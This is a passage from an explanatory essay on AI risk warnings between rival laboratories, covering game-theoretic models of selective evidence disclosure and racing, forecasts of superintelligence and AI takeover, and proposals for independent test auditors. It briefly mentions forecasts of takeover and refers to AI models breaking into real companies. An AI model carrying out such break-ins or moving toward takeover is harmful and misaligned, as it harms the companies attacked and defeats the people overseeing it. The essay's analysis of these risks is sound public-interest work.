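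The laboratories can get stuck in what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Each demands so much evidence of danger before acting that even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. To use invented figures, suppose a safety project costs a laboratory $1 billion and would prevent an accident costing it $20 billion. By the cost-loss rule, the laboratory should act if the chance of the accident is above 5 percent. But if acting alone would also mean losing a lead worth $9 billion, its threshold rises to 50 percent. At a 30 percent risk, two such laboratories would be better off if both acted, but neither would go first.

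When two rivals are developing AI, one could try to persuade the other of a danger by sharing its test results. But the other has reason to suspect exaggeration, since the first would benefit if its rival slowed down. One paper finds that selectively disclosing evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence.

Suppose a laboratory runs 20 unrelated tests on a system. Each test gives an alarming result 10 percent of the time if the system is safe and 40 percent of the time if it is dangerous. Even a safe system will produce at least one alarming result about 88 percent of the time. Suppose also that the laboratory shows a rival one alarming result whenever it has any. If the rival had thought the system 10 percent likely to be dangerous, seeing that result should raise its estimate only to about 11 percent. If it instead saw all 20 results and eight were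 alarming, its estimate should rise to about 98 percent.

The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence for itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". This sounds like the suspicion in the paper's model, although he also had a commercial reason to play down a competitor's achievement.

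Even with verification, a warning could lead a rival to speed up. In Ding's model, the rival accepts that the danger is real but also infers that the laboratory reporting it is probably ahead, and may try to catch up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads therefore stay silent more often. Within a certain range, doubling a laboratory's benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so these accelerations become four times as common.

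In this model, voluntary warnings still lower the expected risk of an accident if the laboratory warns only to prevent one, because it would not accept the competitive loss unless the warning did more good than harm. If a government pays for warnings, they may no longer lower the risk. Neither model measures how real laboratories behave, but both give reasons to doubt that publishing more warnings would alone make everyone safer.

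### Making AI warnings easier to score

Coxon's statement that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade is compatible with any outcome. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within ten years is better because it has a deadline and a minimum probability. But the outcome will not be known before 2036 unless the catastrophe happens sooner.

Forecasts of the steps before a takeover can be checked sooner. If nobody slows AI development and superintelligence has not arrived by November 2027, that will be stronger evidence about Christiano's judgment than the absence of a takeover. If the minister had been equally confident in Christiano and a sceptic who gave superintelligence a 1 percent chance, the minister's confidence in Christiano should fall from 50 to about 40 percent. Forecasters would have to agree beforehand which tests a system must pass to count as superintelligent. They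 could build a record faster by forecasting many smaller events, such as whether a model will break into another real company before June.

A forecast's conditions need equally careful definitions. OpenAI said it had paused some training after the break-ins, but also that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Readers could disagree about whether this was a slowdown. Christiano's forecast of what happens if nobody slows down would be easier to score if he specified what counts as slowing, such as no training run above a certain size for six months.

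Outside access matters most for claims about what a system can do now. A company could register its tests with an independent auditor before running them, and the auditor could report how many gave cause for alarm and how many didn't. This would remove the advantage of showing only the most frightening results. OpenAI's representatives have said the companies need independent auditors if the government won't regulate them. The auditors would need the right to publish findings the company disliked, and someone other than the company would have to choose some of the tests.

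Some evidence would have to stay secret, because publishing an unrepaired software flaw would help attackers. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. But the public cannot score a confidential warning, so the auditor would need to record the date, the probability and the evidence. The auditor would then release them once the flaw was repaired or the deadline had passed.
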